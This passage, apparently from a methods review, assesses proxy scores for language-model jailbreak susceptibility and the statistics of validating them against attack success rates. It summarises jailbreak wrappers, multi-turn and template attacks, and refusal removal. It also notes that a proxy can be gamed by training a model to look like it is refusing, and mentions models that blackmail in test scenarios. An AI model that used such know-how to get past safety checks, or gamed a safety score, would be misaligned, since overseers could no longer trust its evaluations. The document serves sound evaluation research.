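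Lin and colleagues also present the score as an early warning. During training that weakened a model's safety, the score changed before behaviour did in about 76% of runs. During training that strengthened safety, one version of the score changed before the refusal rate in 74% of runs, by a median of 4.4 steps. But it changed before the rate of unsafe answers in only 45% of runs and after it in 48%. The evidence is much better for refusals than for harmful answers.

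The Alignment Quality Index (AQI) uses a simpler idea, that a well-aligned model should represent safe and unsafe text differently. Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, average each text's hidden states over the layers, with learned weights, and measure how well the safe and unsafe texts separate into two clusters:

$$\text{AQI} = 0.5\cdot\frac{1}{\text{XBI}} + 0.5\cdot\text{CHI}$$

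The Xie–Beni index (XBI) is the average squared distance of a text from the centre of its cluster, divided by the squared distance between the two centres. The Calinski–Harabasz index (CHI) is the spread between the clusters divided by the spread within them, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of texts.

Borah and colleagues combine the two because they see XBI as a local measure and CHI as a global one. With only two clusters, however, they measure the same thing. If a share *p* of the *n* texts is safe, the definitions reduce to

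$$\text{CHI} = \frac{p(1-p)(n-2)}{\text{XBI}}$$

With 500 safe and 500 unsafe texts, CHI is always 249.5 times 1/XBI, so the weights can't affect how models rank on a fixed set of texts. Using more texts is also enough to raise the score.

A large separation may have little to do with safety training. The safe prompts are mostly general-knowledge and academic questions, while the unsafe ones include slurs and requests for violence. A model with no safety training could represent the two sets differently because of their topics and wording.

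The validation is also the smallest of the six. It used versions of one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, after three different kinds of training, and tested one version a second time with red-teaming prompts. Borah and colleagues compared AQI with two scores that language models gave to the responses, not with attack success rates. The paper reports one Pearson correlation for each of the four conditions, ranging from 0.76 to 0.87, so the correlations presumably describe agreement across batches of text and not across models.

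Borah and colleagues argue that AQI finds problems that those scores miss. After further training on ordinary chat data, one model's AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68, while one of the two scores fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The comparison doesn't include attack results from before and after the extra training, so it doesn't show whether the model had become easier to break. They also caution that AQI scores from different models aren't comparable without calibration.

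### Predicting a rate from similar models

Evaluators who have already tested many models can use those results to predict how vulnerable the next one is. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, collected responses from 82 models by 24 providers to 2,622 probes, which were single prompts taken from the ends of multi-turn attacks. They could use 79 of the models for prediction.

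The method sends a new model a few of the probes and converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It predicts the new model's attack success rate from the known rates of the models whose responses are most similar. Helm and colleagues then combine this prediction with the new model's success rate on the probes. In each of 200 random splits, they treated the rates of 50 models as known and predicted those of the other 29.

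The combined method was also tested on finding the most vulnerable quarter of models. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.84 with 10 probes and 0.94 with 50, where a perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.25.

Most of the gain at 50 probes comes from the success rate on the probes themselves. Compared with using that rate alone, the combined method cut the average error by 5.2 percentage points with five probes, 2.4 points with 10, and 0.3 points with 50. The weight on the probe success rate rose from 17% with one probe to 84% with 50. The similarity information helps mainly when there are almost no data on the new model. With more probes, the method is close to an ordinary attack success rate from a small sample.

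Probes that a language model had labelled as non-harmful predicted attack success rates about as well as a typical harmful category did. This finding is more relevant to testing without attacks, but the probes came from the same collection of attack conversations as the harmful ones, so ordinary user questions might not predict success rates as well.

The method also worked on 100 versions of one small Gemma model that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions from the developer. Attack success rates ranged from 22% to 80% across these versions, so one published rate can't represent a model in every product that uses it. Finding the most vulnerable versions was harder than finding the most vulnerable models, and the method scored 0.73 on this task with 10 probes and 0.86 with 50.

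The table sets out what each score needs and how its designers tested it.

| Score | What goes in | Checked against | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAS | Hidden states on 22 prompts, plus success rates for 20 other models | Success rate of plain harmful requests | 18 |
| Direct prompting | Answers to 300 plain harmful requests | Any success in 727 attempts by six attacks | 33 |
| GRE Score | Refusal scores on synthetic text | An attack-based ranking | 8 |
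| N-GLARE | Hidden states on four kinds of conversation | Average of 21 red-teaming tests | Over 40 |
| AQI | Hidden states on safe and unsafe text | Scores from language-model judges | 3, one of them tested twice |
| Susceptibility prediction | Answers to 1 to 100 probes, plus success rates for 50 other models | Success rate on 2,622 probes | 79 |

RAS, N-GLARE and AQI need a model's internals, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial models. Direct prompting and susceptibility prediction need only the model's answers.

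### When a cheap proxy is worth having

A proxy that perfectly predicted the attack success rate would add no information, but it would save the work of measuring the rate. How much work a proxy saves matters because the correlations that make proxies attractive can be misleading.

Ranking models by direct prompting saves a lot of computing time when the full test is slow. The six attacks that Beyer and colleagues combined took 1,731 seconds per request on a high-end graphics processor, or about six days per model for 300 requests. Direct prompting took about one second per request, or five minutes per model. A developer with 20 checkpoints would need about 120 days of processor time to attack them all, but could rank them by direct prompting in under two hours and attack the best three in another 18 days. Beyer and colleagues tested this kind of ranking on checkpoints from one type of safety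 training, and direct prompting again gave the best ranking.

RAS saves less time because the test it replaces is already quick. Sending plain requests to one Llama model and judging the answers took 572 seconds, while scoring the model took 545 seconds, including set-up. The set-up can be reused, so scoring five models took 907 seconds, compared with 2,862 for the test. But for five Gemma models, scoring took about six and a half minutes and the test took almost nine hours.

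Those figures assume that the evaluator already has success rates for the reference and calibration models. If the evaluator has to measure them, and each of these models takes as long to test as any other in its family, the score saves time only from the 11th Llama model onwards, or the 7th for Gemma and Qwen. The figures also leave out the time spent choosing layers by eye.

Lin and colleagues report that N-GLARE uses less than 1% of the tokens and running time of red teaming. They count each reading of a conversation as one token, however long the conversation is, and the method needs an existing collection of jailbreak conversations. The savings are probably still large, since the model doesn't have to write any answers.

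Predicting susceptibility can save very little money. In another experiment, Helm and colleagues made about 1.5 million calls to commercial services for about $1,000. At that price, sending all 2,622 probes to a new model costs less than $2, so an evaluator has little reason to accept a prediction from 50 probes unless they have thousands of configurations to check or pay much more per call.

A proxy is also safer for screening checkpoints during training than for approving a release. Suppose 4 of a developer's 40 checkpoints have badly weakened safeguards, and a proxy flags 8 checkpoints, including 3 of those 4. If the developer fully tests only the flagged checkpoints, it runs 8 tests instead of 40 but misses one weak checkpoint. That trade is reasonable during training but not if the missed checkpoint is released, so the version chosen for release needs a full test whatever its proxy score.

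Choosing the best of many checkpoints by proxy score also favours those the proxy happens to overrate. A developer who trains the model to improve the score could raise it without making the model harder to break. Huang and colleagues did not test RAS on models built to evade it.

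## What a correlation with attack success establishes

Suppose a researcher computes a new safety index for twenty models, measures their attack success rates, and reports a rank correlation of 0.9. This is good evidence that the two measures put those twenty models in nearly the same order, given the requests, attacks and judge in that test. It is much weaker evidence that they would agree on other models or attacks, and it doesn't show which measure is right where they disagree.

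Psychologists call agreement between two measures of the same thing convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske (1959) paired it with discriminant validity, which requires a measure to correlate less strongly with measures of different things. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two tests in this way. One measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes, and the other measures resistance to three jailbreak templates. After adjusting for general knowledge, the rank correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Wang and colleagues call this convergent evidence but not evidence of general safety, because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

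A strong correlation also doesn't show what the two measures have in common. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found a correlation of 0.89 between two tests of refusing harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Both correlated at about −0.7 with a test that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. So much of the agreement between the two refusal tests reflects how readily a model refuses requests of any kind.

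### Extreme models and small samples

A few models with no safeguards can produce a high correlation on their own. In this invented example, a higher index score means a riskier model, and models F and G have had their refusals removed.

| Model | Attack success rate | Index |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4 |
| B | 4% | 10 |
| C | 6% | 6 |
| D | 8% | 2 |
| E | 10% | 8 |
| F (refusals removed) | 80% | 80 |
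| G (refusals removed) | 90% | 90 |

Pearson's correlation is 0.996 across all seven models but exactly zero among the five ordinary ones. The index orders five of the ten pairs of ordinary models correctly, which is no better than guessing. The rank correlation for all seven models is 0.64, which is less misleading but is still due entirely to F and G. The Gemma results of Huang and colleagues, where Pearson's correlation was much higher than the rank correlation, may be a milder case of the same problem.

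This is a fault when a developer has to choose between A and E, but the index would still be useful for finding models that have lost their safeguards.

A wide range is enough to produce the effect, even without extreme cases. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) compared two instruments that measure how fast people can breathe out. The correlation was 0.94 across all 17 people, but 0.88 among those with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among the rest.

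Correlations found in small samples can also disappear when more models are tested. Wang and colleagues first ran seven models on the agent test and on R-Judge, which asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Models that were good at recognising harmless records tended to do badly on the agent test (a rank correlation of −0.64), which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Some proxy scores have been validated on only six or eight models, so their correlations could also have arisen by chance.

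### The same order but different values

Two measures can rank models identically and still give very different values. Suppose five models have attack success rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and a proxy gives 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, so the correlation is exactly 1. A developer who releases any model at or below 5% would approve all five using the proxy and none using the attack success rate. Direct prompting likewise ranks models well but greatly understates how often stronger attacks succeed.

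Bland and Altman recommend examining the differences between paired readings. In their data, the average difference between the two instruments was only −2.1 litres per minute, but the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8. About 95% of differences should fall within two standard deviations of the average, so one instrument could read about 80 below the other or 76 above it. They judged this unacceptable for clinical use, although the correlation was 0.94. They also dismiss the significance test usually reported with a correlation, since it would be amazing if two instruments built to measure the same quantity were unrelated.

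The same calculation works for a proxy that predicts attack success rates. If its predictions for new models are right on average but the errors have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, a prediction of 10% is compatible with any rate from 0% to 22%. A developer can use that range, but not a correlation, to decide whether the proxy is good enough. An index in other units, such as dollars per jailbreak, needs this check only if someone converts it into a rate.

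### Noise in both measures

Random error lowers the correlation that a researcher can observe. In this context, reliability is the share of a measure's variation that comes from real differences between models and not from chance. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula, which goes back to Spearman:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_X \cdot \text{rel}_Y}$$

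If an index has a reliability of 0.8 and the attack success rate has a reliability of 0.9, the expected correlation between them is at most about 0.85, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, even if both reflect exactly the same property. An observed correlation of 0.80 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.94. A proponent might present the 0.80 as a sign that the index captures something new, when noise could explain most of the gap between 0.80 and a perfect correlation.

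The reliability of the attack success rate is often below 0.9 for well-defended models, because their rates are close together. Suppose the true rates of a group of models average 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the tester sends each model 200 requests. Sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the reliability is 4 / (4 + 2.4), or 0.63. Even an index that matched the true rates perfectly would have an expected correlation of only 0.79 with the measured rates. With 1,000 requests per model, the reliability would be 0.89 and the expected correlation about 0.95.

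Judging an index by its correlation with attack success rate penalises an index that is better than the rate. As Bland and Altman point out, even a perfect new method won't agree with an old one whose readings vary. A low correlation may therefore be due to flaws in either measure.

### Shared judges, shared prompts and calibration

Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If both measures depend on one judge, a model whose style misleads that judge gets a wrong value on both, which makes the measures agree more than they should. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* derives the effect for errors that add to the true values. For example, if two properties of models are unrelated but half of the variance in each measurement comes from the same errors by the judge, the measurements would have a correlation of 0.5.

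Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found signs of this in practice. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and tested what best predicts whether two of the benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal rank models alike. When they divided the benchmarks into those with a language-model judge and those without, being in the same group strongly predicted similar rankings (a coefficient of 0.526), but testing the same concept did not (−0.058). When they divided the benchmarks into three scoring formats instead, both format and concept predicted similarity, but format was the stronger predictor (0.275 against 0.138). Benchmarks with the same kind of judge often set similar tasks, so these results don't isolate the effect of the judge's errors.

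The results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues may contain another example. They sorted their eight benchmarks into three groups according to how models' scores varied together. They grouped AdvBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, with a benchmark of health questions rather than with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and called what the pair measures "contextual harm". But AdvBench and the health benchmark are also the only two of the eight scored by text matching, so the grouping may partly reflect the scoring method.

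Using the same requests to compute an index and the attack success rate has a similar effect, because an unusually easy or harmless set shifts both. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using one set of harmful requests for their score and a separate set for the success rate.

An index calibrated on the attack success rate will correlate with it to some extent even if the index measures nothing relevant. Suppose a researcher has ten models and five measurements that are pure noise, and chooses the weights that make the weighted sum best fit the ten success rates. On average, the sum will explain 5/9 (56%) of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75. With nine noise measurements, the fit would be perfect. Such an index can be tested only on models that were not used to choose the weights.

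### General capability as a common cause

An index can also correlate with attack success because both depend on how capable a model is. If an index correlates at 0.8 with general capability, resistance to attack correlates at 0.7 with it, and the index and resistance have nothing else in common, their expected correlation is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Compute to 50% risk is especially prone to this confounding, because it rises with model size.

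*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. Its capability score was the weighted combination of 12 capability tests that captured the most variation in the results of 26 chat models, about 71%. The correlation with this score was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The average correlation between two capability tests was 0.675, so these two safety tests followed general capability more closely than many capability tests followed one another. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress in safety.

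On other benchmarks in their study, more capable models scored worse. For example, they were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and good behaviour on this test. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers have to measure the relationship for each benchmark, because they cannot reliably predict it by argument.

Later work on newer models supports that conclusion. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Wang and colleagues found that general knowledge correlated at +0.60 with success on ordinary agent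 tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. A safety index could therefore look better or worse as models become more capable, depending on the behaviour it measures.

An index that follows capability may still predict attack success across ordinary models if the more capable ones also tend to have better safeguards. It fails when safeguards change without a matching change in capability. For example, a copy of a model with its refusals removed is the same size and may have nearly the same general ability, but it complies with far more harmful requests. An index driven by capability would give the original and the copy about the same score.

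### Optimising a correlate

A correlation across existing models doesn't show what will happen when a developer trains a model to improve the index. Medical researchers face the same problem when they use a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement such as cholesterol, in place of an outcome that takes years to observe, such as heart attacks.

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) describes a well-known case in which a correlate failed to predict a treatment's effect. People with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, and hormone therapy after the menopause lowers cholesterol, so many researchers assumed that the therapy would protect the heart. A randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events. Statins lower both cholesterol and cardiac events. A treatment's effect on cholesterol therefore correctly predicts the benefit of statins but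 not the harm of hormone therapy, presumably because hormone therapy also harms the heart in some other way.

Their main argument is that even a perfect correlation isn't enough, and the same reasoning applies to a proxy score for language models. Suppose that after a developer's standard safety training, a model's attack success rate is always half its risk score. A new training method aims to lower the risk score, but for models trained that way the success rate equals the score. The new method could then lower the score and still raise the success rate.

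| Training method | Average risk score | Average attack success rate | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 | 20% | 1 |
| New | 30 | 30% | 1 |

The new method improves the score by 25% but raises the attack success rate by 50%. This could happen with the GradShield score if a model learned to begin its answers like refusals without becoming less likely to give harmful help afterwards.

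In 1989, Prentice proposed criteria that rule out such cases. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, they require that a valid test for a treatment's effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for its effect on the true outcome. The central requirement is that, once the surrogate's value is known, knowing the treatment does not improve the prediction of the outcome. The example violates this requirement because a score of 30 corresponds to a 15% success rate under one training method and 30% under the other. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice, and statisticians have since developed other methods.

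One alternative is to compare effects across many treatments. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that candidate surrogates usually work at the level of individual patients but less often at the level of treatments. A correlation across models is like the patient-level evidence. To get treatment-level evidence, a researcher could apply many defences and training methods, record how much each one changes the index and the attack success rate, and check whether the changes correlate. Huang and colleagues tested only one intervention, removing refusal directions in stages.

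One disappointing result isn't enough to reject a proxy, however. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials in which late-stage cancer was a valid surrogate for death. The trials detected an effect on late-stage cancer 76% of the time but an effect on deaths only 37% of the time, so the surrogate often improved without a clear change in measured deaths. Similarly, if a defence improves a proxy score and successful attacks on 200 requests fall from 10 to 8, the test is too small to show whether the proxy was wrong.

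### A score that ranked successful attacks below failed ones

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested whether a score that recognises harmful requests also predicts which attacks succeed. They distinguish three kinds of validity. Construct validity means that the score ranks requests by the property it was built to detect, here harmful intent. Outcome validity means that it ranks them by whether a particular model gives an answer that a particular judge labels harmful. Decision validity means that a fixed cut-off on the score keeps behaving the same way in use. Evidence for one kind doesn't establish the next.

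They compute their score from the model's internal attention before it answers. They insert three artificial vectors at a fixed place near the start of the prompt and measure how much attention, or weight, the model gives them at the end of the prompt. A classifier trained on 2,000 labelled prompts turns these measurements into a score between 0 and 1. The fixed place matters because most attention-based scores use positions that shift when an attack adds text. The insertion doesn't affect the outcomes, since the model answers the original prompts.

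The main test ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on Llama 3.1 8B, each once in plain form and once inside one of five kinds of jailbreak wrapper. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labeled the answers. The model gave harmful answers to 5 of the 100 harmful requests in plain form and to 27 in wrapped form.

Luo and colleagues report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen case the score should detect gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case it should not. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the order is exactly backwards.

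| Question | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Do plain harmful requests score above plain harmless ones? | 0.936 |
| Do wrapped harmful requests score above wrapped harmless ones? | 0.803 |
| Among wrapped harmful requests, do successful attacks score above failed ones? | 0.220 |
| The same question, for a classifier trained on which attacks succeeded | 0.930 |

The 27 successes and 73 failures form 1,971 pairs of one success and one failure, and the success had the higher score in only about 434 of them. Wrapping made the harmful requests more than five times as likely to succeed but lowered their average score by about 0.22, which made them look safer.

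One plausible reason is that a model tends to refuse requests it clearly recognises as harmful, so the successes are among requests that look less harmful. That would also fit the result for plain requests, where the AUROC for success was 0.128, though only five of them succeeded. Luo and colleagues hypothesise that wrappers may weaken the features their score measures while separately changing whether the model complies.

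The wrong ranking affects which attacks a filter blocks. Luo and colleagues set a cut-off that should block about 5% of harmless prompts. It blocked 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway and only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. Harmful answers therefore fell from 27 to 23. The filter stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have if it blocked the same share of harmless prompts. Of the 65 attacks that passed the filter, 35% succeeded, compared with 27% before filtering.

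The classifier trained on outcomes uses the same internal signals as the original score, so its AUROC of 0.930 shows that the information was available and that the original score failed because it was trained on harmful intent. The outcome-trained classifier reached 0.875 on a kind of wrapper it had not seen in training, but only 0.725 on 350 naturally written jailbreak prompts, where a simple classifier based on the words in the prompt reached 0.651. When a second judge, Qwen3-14B, relabelled the answers, it found only 14 successes, all among the original 27. The outcome-trained classifier's AUROC then fell to 0.883, while the original score's stayed at 0.220.

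Decision validity failed separately. On the collection of naturally written prompts, the score still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.850. But a cut-off chosen on the original harmless prompts caught 3% of the harmful requests, whereas the ideal cut-off would have caught 25%. Adjusting the cut-off would help here, but it can't repair the outcome ranking because it doesn't change which prompts score higher.

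The reversal is well supported for Llama but less general than the headline figure suggests. With each model's own version of the score, the AUROC for success was 0.078 on Qwen, which had only 10 successes, and 0.470 on Mistral, which is close to chance. Seven stronger types of attack gave mixed results on Llama, with an AUROC of 0.19 for one and 0.48 for two others under the main judge. Pooling these comparisons gave 0.313 (interval 0.212 to 0.422). The comparisons reuse so many requests that Luo and colleagues count them as only about 2.5 independent tests. No human checked the labels, and three automatic judges agreed poorly with one another.

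The audit concerns scores for individual prompts, so it doesn't show that proxies for whole models rank the models backwards, but it does show why validation has to use the outcome of interest. The Alignment Quality Index, for example, measures how well a model separates safe text from unsafe text, which is close to what Luo and colleagues' score did well. It doesn't measure whether the model then refuses unsafe requests, and better separation can go with less refusal.

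### Near-perfect and weak correlations

These problems make it hard to justify a new index by its correlation with the attack success rate, because a near-perfect correlation suggests that the index is redundant and a weak one may reflect either new information or noise.

Ren and colleagues describe two benchmarks as a "construct redundancy" because they offered little beyond general capability. They add that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Low correlations between benchmarks are also hard to interpret. Desai and colleagues found that correlations between benchmarks of refusal, or between benchmarks of bias, were often near or below zero, which could mean that some of them are faulty or that their designers reasonably meant different things by the same word.

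An index that correlates almost perfectly with the attack success rate isn't necessarily redundant, because it can still make one important correction. Suppose an index ranks twenty models exactly as the attack success rate does, except that it moves one model down five places and shifts the five models it passes up by one. The squared rank differences sum to 25 + 5 = 30, so the rank correlation is 1 − 180/7,980, or 0.98. If the demoted model gets a low attack success rate by refusing almost everything, the index has made the correction it was meant to make. The proponent should therefore show which models moved and why.

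A weak correlation is easier to interpret if the researcher measures the index twice to estimate its reliability. Suppose two indices each have a correlation of 0.50 with an attack success rate whose reliability is 0.9. If the first index has a reliability of 0.30, the highest correlation to expect is √(0.30 × 0.9), or 0.52, so the index may just be a noisy measure of attack success. If the second has a reliability of 0.95, the highest correlation to expect is 0.92, and noise can't explain why the observed correlation is so much lower. The second index consistently measures something other than attack success, but that could be model size or the length of the answers. To find out whether it is related to safety, the researcher needs another outcome that wasn't defined using either measure, such as what expert attackers later manage to do with the same models.

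## Testing whether an index adds information

The invented models A and B have the same one-shot attack success rate, 5%, but very different rates within 50 attempts. Any number computed from the 5% alone, such as a grade, is the same for both. The rate within 50 attempts can distinguish them because it uses the result of every attempt. An index can therefore distinguish models with equal rates only if it uses more detailed records than the rate does, or new data. The Union Coverage of Maple and colleagues uses more detailed records, and the cost of each attempt would be new data.

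Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point using the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. It implies that relabelling or aggregating a test's results cannot make them more informative about whether the model is safe. The rate is already an aggregate, so an index built from the full records may include information lost in calculating the rate.

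New data can also be useless. The number of letters in a model's name would separate many models with equal rates. An evaluator therefore has to ask four questions about an index, and it makes sense to ask them in this order:

1. Is it repeatable?
2. Does it separate models with equal rates by more than noise would?
3. Does it predict a held-out outcome, one that went into neither measure, once the rate is known?
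4. Does it change a decision?

### Repeatability

Wang and colleagues checked repeatability by randomly splitting a benchmark's items in half, scoring every model on both halves and correlating the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.93 for the main score of R-Judge, which tests whether models recognise unsafe records. This implies a reliability of about 0.96 for the full test.

That score is nevertheless a poor measure of a model's judgment. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models. A jailbreak index can be checked the same way, by calculating its value for a model that refuses everything and for one that complies with everything.

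### Predicting an outcome once the rate is known

Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction that a new measure gives when the old one is already in use. For an index *I*, an attack success rate *R* and an outcome *O*, a common way to test for it is the partial correlation, which removes the part of *I* and *O* that *R* predicts and correlates what is left:

$$r_{IO\cdot R} = \frac{r_{IO}-r_{IR}\,r_{OR}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{IR}^2)(1-r_{OR}^2)}}$$

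Suppose that two indices each have a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome, and that the rate has a correlation of 0.85 with it. The first index has a correlation of 0.93 with the rate, so

$$r_{IO\cdot R} = \frac{0.80-0.93\times 0.85}{\sqrt{(1-0.93^2)(1-0.85^2)}} = \frac{0.0095}{0.194} = 0.05$$

The second has a correlation of only 0.60 with the rate, so

$$r_{IO\cdot R} = \frac{0.80-0.60\times 0.85}{\sqrt{(1-0.60^2)(1-0.85^2)}} = \frac{0.29}{0.421} = 0.69$$

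The rate alone explains 72% of the variation in the outcome. Adding the first index explains no more, but adding the second instead raises the figure to 85%. Both indices correlate with the outcome at 0.80, so reporting only that correlation would make them look equally good. If such an index correlated with the rate at 0.90, its partial correlation with the outcome, controlling for the rate, would be 0.15. The compute index had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the rate.

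Estimating partial correlations precisely takes more models than most validation studies include. With 20 models, the 95% interval around the partial correlation of 0.69 runs from about 0.34 to 0.87, so the second index clearly adds information. The interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.41 to 0.49, so the study does not rule out that the first index adds useful information. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.5, a researcher needs about 30 models, and for 0.3 nearly 90. Samples with several models from the same family need to be larger, because those models tend to resemble each other.

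Wang and colleagues tested whether three safety benchmarks predict success on ordinary agent tasks after adjusting for general knowledge. The largest partial correlation was −0.23. With 18 models, their study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so they don't conclude that the benchmarks add no information.

The outcome also has to vary between models. Wang and colleagues first measured jailbreak resistance with a single template, which 11 of 22 models refused every time. The partial correlation between that outcome and the benchmark of harmful agent tasks was 0.50. When they averaged over three templates, no model had a perfect score, and the partial correlation rose to 0.72.

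Partial correlation can mislead in two ways. First, it removes only a straight-line relationship, so an index calculated as 1 − (1 − rate)<sup>50</sup> could seem to add information about an outcome that follows the same curve, although the index is calculated from the rate alone. Correlating ranks instead of values prevents this for any curve that always rises. Second, the outcome's definition may overlap with the predictor. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), an audit of 32 models for biosecurity risk, reports that capability predicts harmful output after controlling for refusals, with a partial rank correlation of 0.82, but its measure of capability is one of the conditions for counting an output as harmful.

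### A noisy success rate flatters the index

The partial correlation fully controls for the rate only if the evaluator has measured the rate accurately. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In their simulated summer of 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33, still statistically significant. Ice cream sales seemed to predict deaths even after controlling for heat because the ratings captured only part of the heat.

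The measured attack success rate can be a noisy control variable, as the heat ratings were. Suppose an outcome has a correlation of 0.9 with models' true success rates, and a new index is a second noisy measurement of those rates. The index has a reliability of 0.8, and the measured success rate has a reliability of 0.63, as in the earlier example of well-defended models tested on 200 requests. The expected partial correlation between the index and the outcome, controlling for the measured success rate, is then about 0.60, although the index measures nothing new. With 1,000 requests per model, it falls to about 0.3.

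Testing more models would not solve the problem, because Westfall and Yarkoni show that larger samples make the false finding more likely. The leftover correlation is real, and a larger sample detects it more reliably. With 30 observations, moderately strong correlations and a reliability of 0.4, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 12% of the time. With 3,000 observations and weaker correlations, the false positive rate is 48%.

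They recommend a statistical model that accounts for measurement error. A simpler safeguard for jailbreak tests is to compare the index with a rate measured using the same resources. If an index takes an hour to compute, it should outperform the rate from an extra hour of ordinary attacks. Helm and colleagues made roughly this comparison for their prediction from similar models, and the prediction's advantage had almost disappeared by 50 probes.

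### Temporal Logit Observability

The argument for a finer index is clearest when two attacks have the same success rate but work differently. One may keep the model from ever leaning towards a refusal, while another only delays the refusal until it is too late. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, try to detect such differences with Temporal Logit Observability (TLO), which tracks the model's logits while it writes its answer.

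TLO uses a list of 21 compliance phrases, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and a list of 26 refusal phrases, such as "Sorry" and "I cannot". At each step *t*, it averages the ten highest logits among the tokens from each list and takes the difference:

$$S_t = \mu_{\text{cmp}}(t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

A positive margin means the model favours compliance words at that step. Park and colleagues summarise each answer by the margin just before the first word (*S*<sub>0</sub>) and the average margin over the whole answer.

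Margins from different models aren't on the same scale, so Park and colleagues convert each summary to a relative position (RP):

$$\text{RP} = \frac{M_{\text{success}}-M_{\text{harmful}}}{M_{\text{benign}}-M_{\text{harmful}}}$$

*M*<sub>success</sub> is the average for successful attacks, *M*<sub>harmful</sub> is the average for all attacked harmful requests, and *M*<sub>benign</sub> is the average for harmless requests in the same attack wrapper. A value of 0 means successful attacks look like the typical harmful request, and 1 means they look like harmless requests. Applying the formula to both summaries gives two coordinates, RP<sub>A</sub> for the moment before the answer and RP<sub>B</sub> for the answer.

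A template attack has coordinates (0.35, 0.84) on Llama 3.1 8B and (0.14, 0.31) on Qwen2.5 7B. On Llama, successful attacks therefore looked closer to harmful requests before the answer began and nearly harmless once it was under way. The two points are √(0.21² + 0.53²) ≈ 0.57 apart, although the success rates are similar, at 55.0% and 58.3%.

The coordinates partly depend on the success rate by construction. The average for all harmful requests includes the successful ones, which gives

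$$M_{\text{success}}-M_{\text{harmful}} = (1-\text{ASR})(M_{\text{success}}-M_{\text{failed}})$$

At a success rate of 80%, the numerator is a fifth of the difference between successful and failed attacks, and at 5% it is 95% of that difference. Park and colleagues say this is deliberate because they intend TLO to complement the success rate. It also means that a point's distance from the origin partly reflects the success rate. The published values for their 12 combinations of model and attack give a rank correlation of about −0.74 between that distance and the success rate. The right test of whether TLO adds information is therefore to compare only combinations with similar success rates.

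Park and colleagues found nine such pairs, with success rates at most five points apart. They tested four models with three types of attack: an optimised string, a multi-turn conversation and a template.

| Pair | Difference in success rate (points) | Distance (95% interval) | Successes out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama string, Llama conversation | 3.3 | 3.16 (2.03 to 6.38) | 5 and 3 |
| Llama string, Mistral conversation | 3.3 | 3.06 (1.93 to 6.26) | 5 and 3 |
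| Llama template, Mistral string | 1.7 | 1.01 (0.73 to 1.35) | 33 and 34 |
| Gemma template, Qwen conversation | 1.7 | 0.63 (0.38 to 1.13) | 23 and 24 |
| Llama template, Qwen template | 3.3 | 0.57 (0.24 to 1.03) | 33 and 35 |
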